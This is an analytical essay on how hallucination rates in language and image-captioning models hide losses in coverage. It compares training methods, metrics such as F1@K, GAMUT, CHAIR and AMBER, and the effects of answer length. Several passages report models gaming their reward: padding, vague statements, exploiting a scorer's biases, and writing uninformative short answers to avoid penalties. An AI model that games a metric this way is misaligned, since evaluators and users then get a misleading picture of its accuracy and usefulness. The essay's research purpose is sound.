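Leaving out doubtful claims requires a signal that separates likely errors from likely successes, and a model's own wording is a poor one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. These figures imply that deleting every hedged answer would remove about 17% of the answers and lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. To improve much more than this, a model would need another way to identify likely errors, such as comparing repeated answers or learning to recognize them in training.

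### Training a model with an all-or-nothing reward

Chen and colleagues shortened Qwen3-8B's biographies by training it with binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. The training prompts are real chatbot requests that call for factual answers, each paired with up to ten web pages fetched in advance. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. For each response, a search picks out eight relevant passages from the pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole response with them. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Under the verifier's instructions, "omitting information is not a factual error", so a brief answer or an admission of ignorance can earn the full reward. A response can also earn it while making claims that the passages neither support nor contradict.

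Training raises the probability of responses that score above the average of their group of eight and lowers the probability of the others. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the original one, and β sets how much that movement costs. In theory, the best new distribution is

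π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of response y and r(y) is its reward. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, every error-free response gets the same boost, and the error-free responses keep their probabilities relative to one another. Chen and colleagues offer this as the reason that the method leaves the model's other abilities intact.

But the responses can still get shorter. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, a response of 10 claims passes 35% of the time and one of 20 claims 12% of the time. After ideal training, a model that originally wrote both lengths equally often would write the short one about three times as often as the long one. The all-or-nothing rule itself favours brevity, and the effect is stronger when the model knows less about a subject.

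Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with four other ways of training the same model:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the most factual of eight responses to each prompt.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. The two responses in a pair differed in length by less than 10%, so that the model would not learn simply to write less.
- Reinforcement learning with a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward.
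- Reinforcement learning with the VeriScore measure of factual precision as the reward.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. WildHallucination contains prompts for long answers about people, places and other subjects, and PopQA contains short factual questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model, and adjusts the win rate for length.

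| Training | Biographies, unsupported | WildHallucination, unsupported | PopQA, wrong | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| SFT | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 53.9% |

The biographies are the best evidence that the trained model omits selectively. The claim counts given earlier imply that the average number of wrong claims (strictly, those without support in the retrieved passages) fell from 21.2 to 5.0, whereas random deletion to the same length would have left about 9.6. The average number of correct claims fell by only 0.2, so the trained model's biographies have a better penalty score if the penalty for a wrong claim is more than about 1% of the credit for a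 correct one. Few readers would prefer the longer version, provided that the correct claims are as useful as before.

DPO, whose training pairs were matched for length, lowered the hallucination rate on biographies by only 9 points, against 30 for Binary RAR. Much of the larger drop could come from the model being free to write less, but it could also come from Binary RAR scoring new responses throughout training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of old ones. This comparison can't separate the two causes.

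After training, the model declined 55.2% of the short questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from about 20% to 18% and wrong answers from 71% to 27%. When Chen and colleagues told the trained model to guess whenever it was unsure, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. The lower hallucination rate therefore came from choosing when to answer rather than from greater knowledge, although users would still see far fewer false answers.

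The model's general answers seem to have stayed about as good on AlpacaEval. Its length-adjusted win rate fell by 0.8 points and its unadjusted rate fell from 59.4% to 59.3%, while its answers got shorter. Language-model judges tend to rate detailed answers higher, and in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, correcting a factual error raised a judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A judge like that would probably have marked down a serious loss of detail. However, most everyday requests don't ask for a biography, so a steady win rate is little evidence about the quality of the biographies. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any of their ten tests of general ability dropped by more than 10%, which limits how bad the published figures could get.

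### How the method fails

A model can leave out too much. When Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which earned the reward and lowered the hallucination rate but did worse on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 fixed the problem. They don't name the model in this test, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, for which they chose 0.003 in the main experiment. The headline results for Qwen3-8B used the weaker setting of 0.001, and its win rate held up. The right setting therefore seems to vary by model, and a developer who tracked only the hallucination rate couldn't tell that the setting was wrong.

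The formula for the ideal distribution doesn't predict this failure. At either setting, exp(1/β) is so large that the ideal model would almost never write a response with an error, and the error-free responses would have the same relative probabilities. The difference must come from real training running for a limited number of steps. The practical result therefore depends on a setting that hardly matters in the theory, which is a reason to be cautious about the theoretical guarantee.

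The model trained on VeriScore went wrong in another way. Besides the padding and overly general statements described earlier, Chen and colleagues mention a tendency to make fewer claims. On WildHallucination its unsupported fraction was 29.5%, practically the same as Binary RAR's 29.2%. But its AlpacaEval win rate was 42.2% against 53.9%. Two models with the same hallucination rate thus differed greatly in how good a judge found their answers, and the rate gave no hint of it. (The damage was smaller in Qwen3-4B, where the VeriScore reward lowered the win rate from 41.7% to 38.4%.)

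Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward. VeriScore gives partial credit, so adding an easy true claim raises the score of a response that still contains errors. Under Binary RAR, that response fails with or without the added claim. Making the reward binary was not enough on its own. When they used VeriScore with a pass mark of 50%, the model still learned to exploit the scorer's stylistic biases. Another variant rewarded the percentage of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and the model produced correct but less relevant statements. Binary RAR, which checks the response as a whole, worked best of the versions they tried.

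Vague text can still pass that check, since a sentence such as "colleagues valued her work" contradicts no document. Only the KL term can discourage such sentences, by penalizing the model for departing from its usual way of writing. Some other researchers instead add a term for detail to the reward.

### What a steady number of correct claims leaves open

The average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 before training to 8.6 after. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that their model removes uncertain statements and keeps the facts it is confident about. This is the most natural reading, but the averages would be the same in several less favourable cases.

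The correct claims might change even if their number stays the same. If a new version of the Varga biography left out "her birthplace was Szeged" and added "she was a scientist", it would still have six correct claims. But the reader would lose a fact and learn nothing new, since the biography already calls her a hydrologist.

The trained model's correct facts might also be less specific. A model could replace two or three precise, correct facts per biography with vague versions of its former errors, and the average number of correct facts would stay near 8.6. Chen and colleagues give an example that points the other way. Asked about American states named after royalty, the original model made errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island, while the trained model avoided them and added relevant examples. However, this is a single example, and they chose it as an illustration.

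The average could also hide differences between subjects, since biographies of famous people might gain a few correct claims while those of obscure people lose most of theirs. Chen and colleagues mention that the trained model's long answers include open statements of uncertainty about particular people or facts, which are presumably more common when the person is obscure. Readers who mostly ask about obscure people could then be served worse than the average suggests.

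An evaluator could settle most of this by checking, for each pair of biographies, whether the new version keeps each correct claim from the original intact, makes it vaguer or drops it. A score such as F1@K, which combines precision with a target number of supported claims, would show when a biography had become too short but not when it had become too vague.

### The reverse case of o3 and o1

In an older example, OpenAI's o3 answered more questions than the earlier o1 and had a higher hallucination rate. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts on people. Accuracy was 0.59 for o3 and 0.47 for o1, and the hallucination rates were 0.33 and 0.16. Judged by hallucination rate alone, o3 was about twice as bad.

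Each model's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to less than 1, which suggests that both are shares of all questions and that refusals make up the rest. If so, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 attempted 63%, and about 36% of o3's attempted answers and 25% of o1's would be wrong. These error rates still differ, but by less than the published rates. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produced more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones, but it said that the cause needed more research.

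If o1 had attempted 92% of the questions and kept its error rate of 25%, it would have got about 23% of all questions wrong. By this rough calculation, extra attempts would account for about 7 of the 17 points between the models, and o3's higher error rate for the other 10. The true contribution of extra attempts is probably larger, because the questions o1 skipped were presumably harder than the ones it answered. Only results for each question could show whether o3 was less accurate on the questions both models attempted.

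o3 was also not clearly the worse model. By answering more often, it gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions than o1. On the penalty score, o3 scores higher than o1 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 of the credit for a right one. Someone brainstorming with search at hand might reasonably prefer o3, while someone copying the answers into a reference work would want o1. The tradeoff on SimpleQA is similar but smaller, with o3 giving 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per hundred.

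### Hallucination F1

These comparisons all need some way to count the right answers that a model gives up. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, propose one for methods built on the same base model. Suppose that after training a model gives C right answers and X wrong ones, and refuses R⁻ questions that the base model answered correctly. Then

precision = C / (C + X)

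recall = C / (C + R⁻)

and Hallucination F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2C / (2C + X + R⁻). Recall here means the share of what the model apparently knew that it still says. Refusing a question that the base model got wrong costs nothing.

Altinisik and colleagues used Hallucination F1 to test VeriFY, which trains a model to generate a follow-up question about its first answer and to decline if the two answers are inconsistent. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-3B without this training got 55.5% right and 40.5% wrong. A rival method that samples several answers and declines if they disagree cut wrong answers to 1.7%, but it also cut right answers to 14.8%, and its Hallucination F1 was 41.2. One version of VeriFY got more wrong, 13.7%, but it got 50.0% right and had a Hallucination F1 of 82.0.

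The score can also penalise a method that many users would welcome. Altinisik and colleagues don't give a Hallucination F1 for the base models, but their definition implies one, because a base model can't refuse a question it answered correctly and so has 100% recall. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives an F1 of 91.5, slightly above the 91.0 of the best VeriFY version, even though VeriFY reduced wrong answers from 14.8% to 9.7%. The formula treats a wrong answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. A penalty score with L = 1 puts VeriFY slightly ahead instead, at 66.1 against 65.1. When results are this close, the ranking depends on how harmful one considers a wrong answer, which varies by use.

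Hallucination F1 also counts a lucky guess by the base model as knowledge, so a method loses points if the trained model declines to answer that question. Evaluators can't use the score to compare o3 with o1, or models from different companies, because it needs a shared base model to define what was known. For biographies, they would have to match individual claims before and after training, and Chen and colleagues' averages don't include that information.

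### Whether omission can be free

Binary RAR removed 16.2 wrong claims per biography at a net cost of 0.2 correct ones. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a theoretical reason not to expect such favourable terms indefinitely. They treat a model's memory for arbitrary facts as a test in which it must accept true statements and reject plausible false ones. True statements are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones, and the model has limited memory for storing them. If it wrongly rejects a share f of the true statements and wrongly accepts a share e of the false ones, the theorem implies that it needs at least

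(1 − f) · log₂((1 − f)/e) + f · log₂(f/(1 − e))

bits of memory per fact. A model that recognises every fact (f = 0) and accepts 5% of false statements needs about 4.3 bits. With the same memory, it could lower the 5% to about 1.3%, but only by rejecting a fifth of the true statements as well. Guo and Li conclude that adjusting a model's answers after training moves it along this trade-off and can't take it beyond.

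The limit applies to a model that uses its memory perfectly. Qwen3-8B was evidently far from that, because it learned to leave out many claims while losing almost no correct ones. Once a model has dropped its easily recognised errors, the theory predicts that lowering the hallucination rate further will remove more correct claims too, unless the model gets more memory for such facts or can look them up. Guo and Li note that retrieved documents help because the model no longer has to store the facts itself.

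## The view that a rate needs a measure of coverage beside it

Binary RAR removed many wrong claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies and almost no correct ones. Other rewards for precision have removed far more correct claims. In one experiment in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-14B's factuality reward depended only on the estimated truth of the claims it made. On LongWiki, a set of questions that call for encyclopedic answers, the fraction of its claims that were unsupported fell from 56.5% to 27.6%, but the average number of supported claims, counting no more than 32 per answer, also fell, from about 21 to 12. When the reward also covered a checklist of facts that the original model had stated correctly in earlier samples, the unsupported fraction fell only to 44.8%, but the number of supported claims rose slightly, to about 22.

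Anyone who saw only the hallucination rates would choose the model that lost nearly half its correct claims, so some researchers count a lower rate as progress only if coverage hasn't fallen. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, argue that in sensitive fields an omission can be as harmful as a false statement. A medical answer that correctly lists four mild side effects of a drug but leaves out the dangerous one has an unsupported fraction of 0%.

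To measure coverage, an evaluator has to decide what the answer should contain. Researchers have tried setting a target number of facts, listing the expected facts, and writing a detailed rubric for each question.

### Recall@K and F1@K

The developers of SAFE introduced the target number in 2024. For a response with S supported claims and a target of K,

Recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

The F1@K score is the harmonic mean of Recall@K and factual precision P:

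F1@K = 2 · P · Recall@K / (P + Recall@K)

Song and colleagues adopted F1@K as the main VeriScore. Under F1@K, a response with no supported claims scores zero. For each type of task, they set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested.

Three versions of the Varga biography show how much depends on K. The original has six supported claims out of ten, the version that omits five doubtful claims has four out of five, and the one-sentence version ("Ilse Varga was a hydrologist") has one out of one.

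| Version | Precision | Recall@4 | F1@4 | Recall@10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 100% | 0.75 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Five doubtful claims omitted | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 40% | 0.53 |
| One sentence | 100% | 25% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.18 |

The one-sentence biography has the best precision but the worst F1 at both targets, because the score is designed to penalize answers with too few claims. For the other two versions, the ranking depends on the target. Leaving out the doubtful claims raises F1 with a target of 4 and lowers it with a target of 10. The ranking switches between K = 5 and K = 6, and nothing about Ilse Varga gives an evaluator a reason to choose the lower or the higher value.

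K also determines how much the score encourages guessing. As long as a response has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (C + K), where C is the total number of claims. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At K = 10 the original biography scores 0.60, so adding any claim more than 30% likely to be supported would raise its expected score. In the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, that corresponds to a penalty of only about 0.43 for a wrong claim. Once a response has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average existing claim.

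*Beyond Precision* objects that the behaviour of other models is a poor guide to K, because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. A median also depends on which models are included. Adding several verbose models raises K and lowers the recall of every brief answer.

This is a fair objection to any single value of K, but it is weaker against a comparison made at several values. A response with more supported claims and higher precision than another can't score lower at any K. The choice of K matters only when one response is more precise and the other has more supported claims, in which case the evaluator has to decide how much to value detail. Dejl and colleagues also point out that the score doesn't identify what is missing, and changing K can't fix that.

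### Checking an answer against a list of facts

Dejl and colleagues start from a set of background texts that they assume contains all the key information for a question. Their comprehensiveness score is the share of relevant facts from those texts that the answer includes. They compared three ways to calculate it, all of which use language models:

- The entailment method splits the answer and the texts into short statements, removes irrelevant ones, and checks pairs of statements to see whether one implies the other.
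- The question-and-answer method writes questions about the texts and the answer, answers each question from both, and compares the results.
- The end-to-end method gives a model the question, the texts and the answer, and tells it to list the covered and missing facts.

The entailment method requires many comparisons. Checking an answer of 20 statements against background texts with 60 relevant statements takes 5,940. The method is also the least accurate. When people checked its output on 50 examples, it was fully correct on 48%, compared with 66% for the question-and-answer method and 88% for the end-to-end method.

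Dejl and colleagues also ran a larger automatic test on answers that reflected known parts of conflicting source texts, so they knew roughly how complete each answer should be. The best end-to-end version agreed with those expectations 85% of the time, and the best question-and-answer version 81%. The end-to-end method depended more on which model ran it, with a standard deviation across five models of 0.044, compared with 0.009 for the question-and-answer method.

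The two better methods give different coverage scores even when they rank the same model first. Dejl and colleagues gave five open models 500 questions from a Reddit forum, each with three relevant web texts, and instructed the models to answer comprehensively. Both methods ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 with the question-and-answer method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method, probably because the question-and-answer method breaks the texts into finer details. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how finely the evaluator divided the facts.

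A list of facts can detect vagueness, which is an important advantage over Recall@K. In the entailment method, a statement covers a fact only if it implies that fact, so "born in 1931" covers "born in the twentieth century", but not vice versa. If a model replaces the precise date with the century, Recall@K may even go up, but the fact "born in 1931" is no longer covered. Chakrabarti's steered models might have made such replacements, and a check against reference facts could have detected them.

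Treating every fact as equally important would be a mistake, since few readers care as much about the date of Varga's textbook as about her profession. *Beyond Precision* therefore has a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the importance of a fact is their weighted sum, and

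weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

Suppose the reference list has four facts about Varga, weighted by importance: 2 for her profession, 1.5 for her work on the Tisza, 1 for her birth year and 0.5 for the textbook's date. A biography that covers only the first two has a plain recall of 50% and a weighted recall of 70%.

The experiments tested six models on biographies and two other sets of prompts. The paper's summary is that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for the biographies and for LongForm, a set of varied instructions, where GPT-4o-mini had 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall. But on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

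Precision on biographies ranged from 6.3% to 14.1%, whereas human checkers gave the older ChatGPT 58.3% on the same 183 people. The verifier in *Beyond Precision* rejects any claim that its retrieved documents don't support, and those documents yielded an average of only 11.4 reference facts per person. The low scores therefore probably reflect the limited evidence more than the models' accuracy.

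### Rubrics for different kinds of question

Some questions have no fixed list of required facts. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, two answers can name entirely different dishes and be equally good. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* introduces GAMUT, a benchmark designed to allow for this. It has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question has a rubric of about 15 yes-or-no checks, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted from web research and human annotators revised.

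For a question with seven acceptable dishes, one essential check requires the answer to name at least two. Seven less important checks, one for each dish, give extra credit. Naming a dish outside the list has no effect. Other checks test whether the steps of a process appear in the right order. For 98% of the questions, the rubric contains at least one item more complicated than a single fact.

The checks fall into three tiers of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Within a tier, if an answer meets M checks, half meets H, omits O and contradicts X, its score is

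(M + 0.5H − 2X) / (M + H + O + 2X)

An answer that meets six checks and omits four scores 0.60. Guessing at one of the omitted facts changes the score to 0.70 if the guess is right and about 0.36 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than about 70% sure. In the Varga example, F1@K would reward a guess at much lower confidence. Two measures that both include coverage can therefore favor opposite choices about whether to guess.

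Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%, and omitted far more of the checks (29.2%) than it contradicted (4.1%). Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest contradictions, at 2.6%, but omitted 38.6% and came third. Of the checks each model addressed, Opus 4.8 contradicted about 4.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 5.8%, so Opus 4.8's lead on accuracy isn't just a result of addressing fewer checks. A ranking by error rate would put Opus 4.8 first, but a reader who wanted a complete answer would still have reason to choose Gemini.

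Between Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8, contradictions halved, from 5.2% to 2.6%, while omissions rose from 32.6% to 38.6%. With the double penalty for contradictions, the GAMUT score improved from 50.5% to 53.1%. But on a text-only version, in which the question names the object so that the model doesn't have to recognise it, the score fell from 62.1% to 59.9%. Whether the newer model is better at giving complete and accurate answers seems to depend on whether it has to identify the object first.

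GAMUT can't replace the unsupported fraction, because it penalises only statements that contradict the rubric, not false claims about anything else. It may also favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may more easily cover facts that it selected itself. The researchers tested for bias in the grading, and Claude Opus 4.8 as judge produced the same ranking as Gemini. But both judges used the same rubrics, so their agreement can't rule out a bias in the rubrics.

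### Objects in images

Image description provides the best test of whether methods reduce hallucination by making models produce fewer claims. A photograph shows a limited number of objects, and annotators can list them before any model describes it.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the standard measure, CHAIR. It has two versions:

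CHAIR-i = objects mentioned that are not in the image / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one such object / all captions

CHAIR-i is the counterpart of the unsupported fraction. In one example, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects it mentioned was absent, so CHAIR-i was 0.33. A caption that mentioned only the woman and the phone scored zero.

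The original CHAIR has no measure of coverage. Rohrbach and colleagues knew that captions can miss important objects, but regarded captions as summaries that needn't mention everything. Later researchers often add object recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes it to make sure a method doesn't reduce hallucination by leaving out content.

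Coverage was part of the AMBER benchmark from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images with objects from 337 categories, compared with the 80 that CHAIR uses. AMBER has its own per-object CHAIR score and a measure called Hal, the share of descriptions with at least one false object. It also has

Cover = annotated objects mentioned / all annotated objects

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER averages these scores over images, whereas the usual CHAIR pools objects over the whole set. The two per-object rates therefore aren't directly comparable.

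Cover is easy to leave out, even though AMBER provides it. The headline AMBER score combines CHAIR with an F1 score on yes-or-no questions and doesn't include Cover. *PruneHal* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing hallucination, describes Cover as AMBER's measure of comprehensiveness but uses only the other three measures in its experiments. Readers of those AMBER results can't tell whether the method made the descriptions more accurate or just less informative.

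Better coverage doesn't have to come with a larger share of false objects. Among the nine models in the original AMBER test, GPT-4V had both the lowest share of false objects (4.6%) and the highest Cover (67.1%), compared with 5.5% and 49.4% for Qwen-VL. But GPT-4V had a the higher Hal score, with at least one false object in 30.7% of its descriptions, against 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. A model that says more can score worse on Hal, or on any other measure of the share of answers with an error, even if it is more accurate per object.

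### Six methods for reducing false objects

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) examined whether methods for reducing hallucination also cut coverage. They applied six methods to three older open models with 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. All six work while the model is writing, without retraining the model itself. VCD and M3ID compare the model's predictions with those it makes when the image is distorted or missing, and favour words that depend on the image. AGLA and CAAC change how the model attends to the image, while CEI and AFTER modify its internal activations.

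The CHAIR test used 500 photographs and the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." The table gives LLaVA-NeXT's results on both benchmarks, and all figures except length are percentages.

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall | Tokens (CHAIR) | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 9.1 | 64.7 | 173 | 50.3 | 61.1 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 10.7 | 69.9 | 171 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
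| M3ID | 40.8 | 12.3 | 65.2 | 190 | 61.3 | 60.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 152 | 48.2 | 60.5 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 9.8 | 64.5 | 140 | 51.1 | 60.7 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 8.2 | 59.4 | 173 | 50.3 | 59.9 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 9.3 | 62.9 | 216 | 35.6 | 58.7 |

Hallucination and coverage tended to rise and fall together. The correlation between CHAIR-s and recall was 0.73, and the correlation between Hal and Cover on AMBER was 0.70. AGLA and AFTER lowered both CHAIR-s and recall, while VCD and M3ID raised both. On AMBER, however, M3ID did worse on both measures, with a higher Hal and a slightly lower Cover. Fazli and colleagues call the general pattern "risk suppression", meaning that a method avoids errors by claiming less.

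Each correlation rests on only seven points, the unmodified model and six methods, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.73 runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.96, and leaving out VCD alone lowers the correlation to about 0.47. The published results for the other two models strengthen the case, with correlations on CHAIR of about 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER the correlations are about 0.77 and 0.20, so the pattern is weak in one of the six comparisons.

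CHAIR-s and Hal count whole descriptions, so some of their correlation with coverage could be automatic. But CHAIR-i, which doesn't have this problem, also correlates with recall, at about 0.58 for LLaVA-NeXT, 0.89 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.84 for InstructBLIP. So the link between fewer errors and less coverage isn't only a result of how CHAIR-s is calculated.

CAAC and CEI, both from Fazli's own research group, were the two methods that reduced CHAIR-s on LLaVA-NeXT and kept recall. The reductions were small, at 15 and 12 captions out of 500, and the share of false objects rose with CEI from 9.1% to 9.8%. Both methods lowered recall on LLaVA-1.5, from 79.6% to 74.4% with CAAC and to 68.6% with CEI.

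AGLA's result on LLaVA-NeXT is relevant to Chakrabarti's argument from matching lengths, because AGLA lowered recall by 5.3 points while the average caption stayed at 173 tokens. A check on length alone would have missed the loss. CAAC, by contrast, shortened captions by 12% without losing recall.

If these methods had improved how the models process images, the models should also have answered questions about images more accurately. Fazli and colleagues tested this on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require the image. Each method raised overall accuracy on at most one of the three models, and most changes were small. The researchers say that risk suppression describes the pattern in the scores and doesn't explain how each method works. They used each method's default settings, so tuning might have improved some results.

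### Ending the caption early

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this more directly, with a method that includes a rule for stopping. The method estimates how much the image, the prompt and the text so far each influence the next token. Two parts of it strengthen the influence of the image. A third part ends the caption at a possible stopping point if the image's share of the influence on the next token is below a threshold, set at 7% for LLaVA-1.5.

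They tested the method with and without its early-stopping rule on three models. The table compares both versions with the unmodified model.

| Model | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8 → 46.2 → 41.0 | 13.4 → 11.3 → 10.9 | 78.6 → 79.4 → 77.3 | 99.8 → 95.5 → 85.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.8 → 53.2 → 47.4 | 16.5 → 14.0 → 13.4 | 73.6 → 74.6 → 72.3 | 101.3 → 105.7 → 93.9 |
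| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59.2 → 52.3 → 45.0 | 17.6 → 14.2 → 12.4 | 75.8 → 78.0 → 74.9 | 105.3 → 95.5 → 83.5 |

Early stopping produced 51% to 67% of the total reduction in CHAIR-s. In LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR-s from 46.2% to 41.0% by making the captions 11% shorter, and recall fell by 2.1 points. The share of false objects fell much less, from 11.3% to 10.9%, and most of the improvement in that share had already come from the other two parts.

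Those two parts also raised recall in all three models while lowering both hallucination measures. This important exception to the pattern in the study by Fazli and colleagues suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable. The full method, with early stopping, lost those gains in recall. Wang and colleagues note that shorter outputs can trivially lower CHAIR scores, and they report recall and length, so readers can see this loss. Without those figures, early stopping would look like the most successful part of the method.

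VCD had opposite effects on hallucination in the two studies. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 48.8% to 44.8%, while Fazli and colleagues found that it raised the figure from 46.6% to 53.8%. Differences in settings presumably explain this. But recall moved in the same direction as hallucination in both studies, falling by 1.8 points in the first and rising by 0.4 in the second.

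### Objections to requiring coverage

Reference lists are never complete. Object recall with CHAIR counts only 80 kinds of object, so a caption gets no credit for correctly mentioning anything else. The background texts for a written answer can also be wrong, and Dejl and colleagues warn that a model could lose points for leaving out misinformation. Gaps unrelated to a method do not undermine a comparison with its control, because both are scored against the same list. This is the usual defence of incomplete lists, but it fails if the method changes which kinds of detail the model mentions, for example by shifting captions from listed objects to colours and textures. An evaluator could check for this by examining a sample of the facts that only one version includes.

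Measuring coverage can also encourage padding, because Recall@K gives every supported claim the same credit, even one that is useless to the reader. A higher F1@K doesn't guarantee better answers overall. On Factory, another set of prompts for long answers, the Qwen2.5-14B model trained only for truthfulness raised its F1@64 from 0.262 to 0.296 with about the same recall. Yet it won only 15.3% of comparisons on overall quality, apparently against the original model. F1@K evidently didn't capture whatever the judge disliked. The scores don't show what that was, and language-model judges have their own biases.

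Irrelevant claims don't raise recall measured against a reference list, which removes the incentive to add them for that purpose, but they don't lower recall either. In *Beyond Precision*, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact on LongFact, compared with 5.2 for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's recall was only 1.8 points higher, and its precision was 10 points lower.

Extra claims that are true make the problem worse, because they lower the unsupported fraction while leaving coverage unchanged. Adding ten true but irrelevant statements to the original Varga biography would cut its rate from 40% to 20% without removing any of its four errors. Steady coverage of a good reference list is strong evidence against omission, but it doesn't rule out padding. The number of unsupported claims per response would reveal that nothing had been corrected, because it would stay at four.

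The hardest objection to answer is that some people don't want full coverage. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired users of automatic captions differed on whether they preferred coverage or correctness. For someone who can't check the picture, a short caption without a false object may be better than a fuller one with a mistake. Supporters of a coverage measure can accept this, since publishing coverage doesn't oblige anyone to maximise it. But the rule that a lower hallucination rate counts as progress only if coverage doesn't fall is too strict for users who prefer correctness. The rule makes more sense when the prompt requests detail, as in the CHAIR test by Fazli and colleagues, than for AMBER's "Describe this image", which a short, accurate caption can satisfy.

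## Whether length by itself changes the rate

The early-stopping rule for image captions lowered hallucination scores partly by making the captions shorter. Written answers vary far more in length than captions, and models differ in how much they write when the prompt doesn't specify a length. If longer answers have a higher error rate per claim, two models with the same knowledge can have different hallucination rates because one writes longer answers.

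### One model at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the requested length. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore set and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The model always took its most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the differences don't come from random sampling.

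In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These changes are large as a share of the errors. Asking the same model for 100 words instead of 500 cuts the unsupported fraction of the biographies from 9.5% to 5.5%, a relative reduction of 42%. For the descriptions, the reduction is 39%. The smallest reduction that Chakrabarti achieved by steering was 35%, so changing the requested length can have an effect of similar size.

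Suppose two companies sell this GPT-4o under different names, one with a default length of 100 words and the other with a default of 500. A tester who used the defaults would report hallucination rates of 5.5% and 9.5% and might conclude that the first company has the better model. Differences in length can also hide a real improvement. If a new model made a fifth fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4o at every length, its rate at 500 words would be 7.6%, which is higher than GPT-4o's rate at 100 words and almost the same as GPT-4o's rate at 200.

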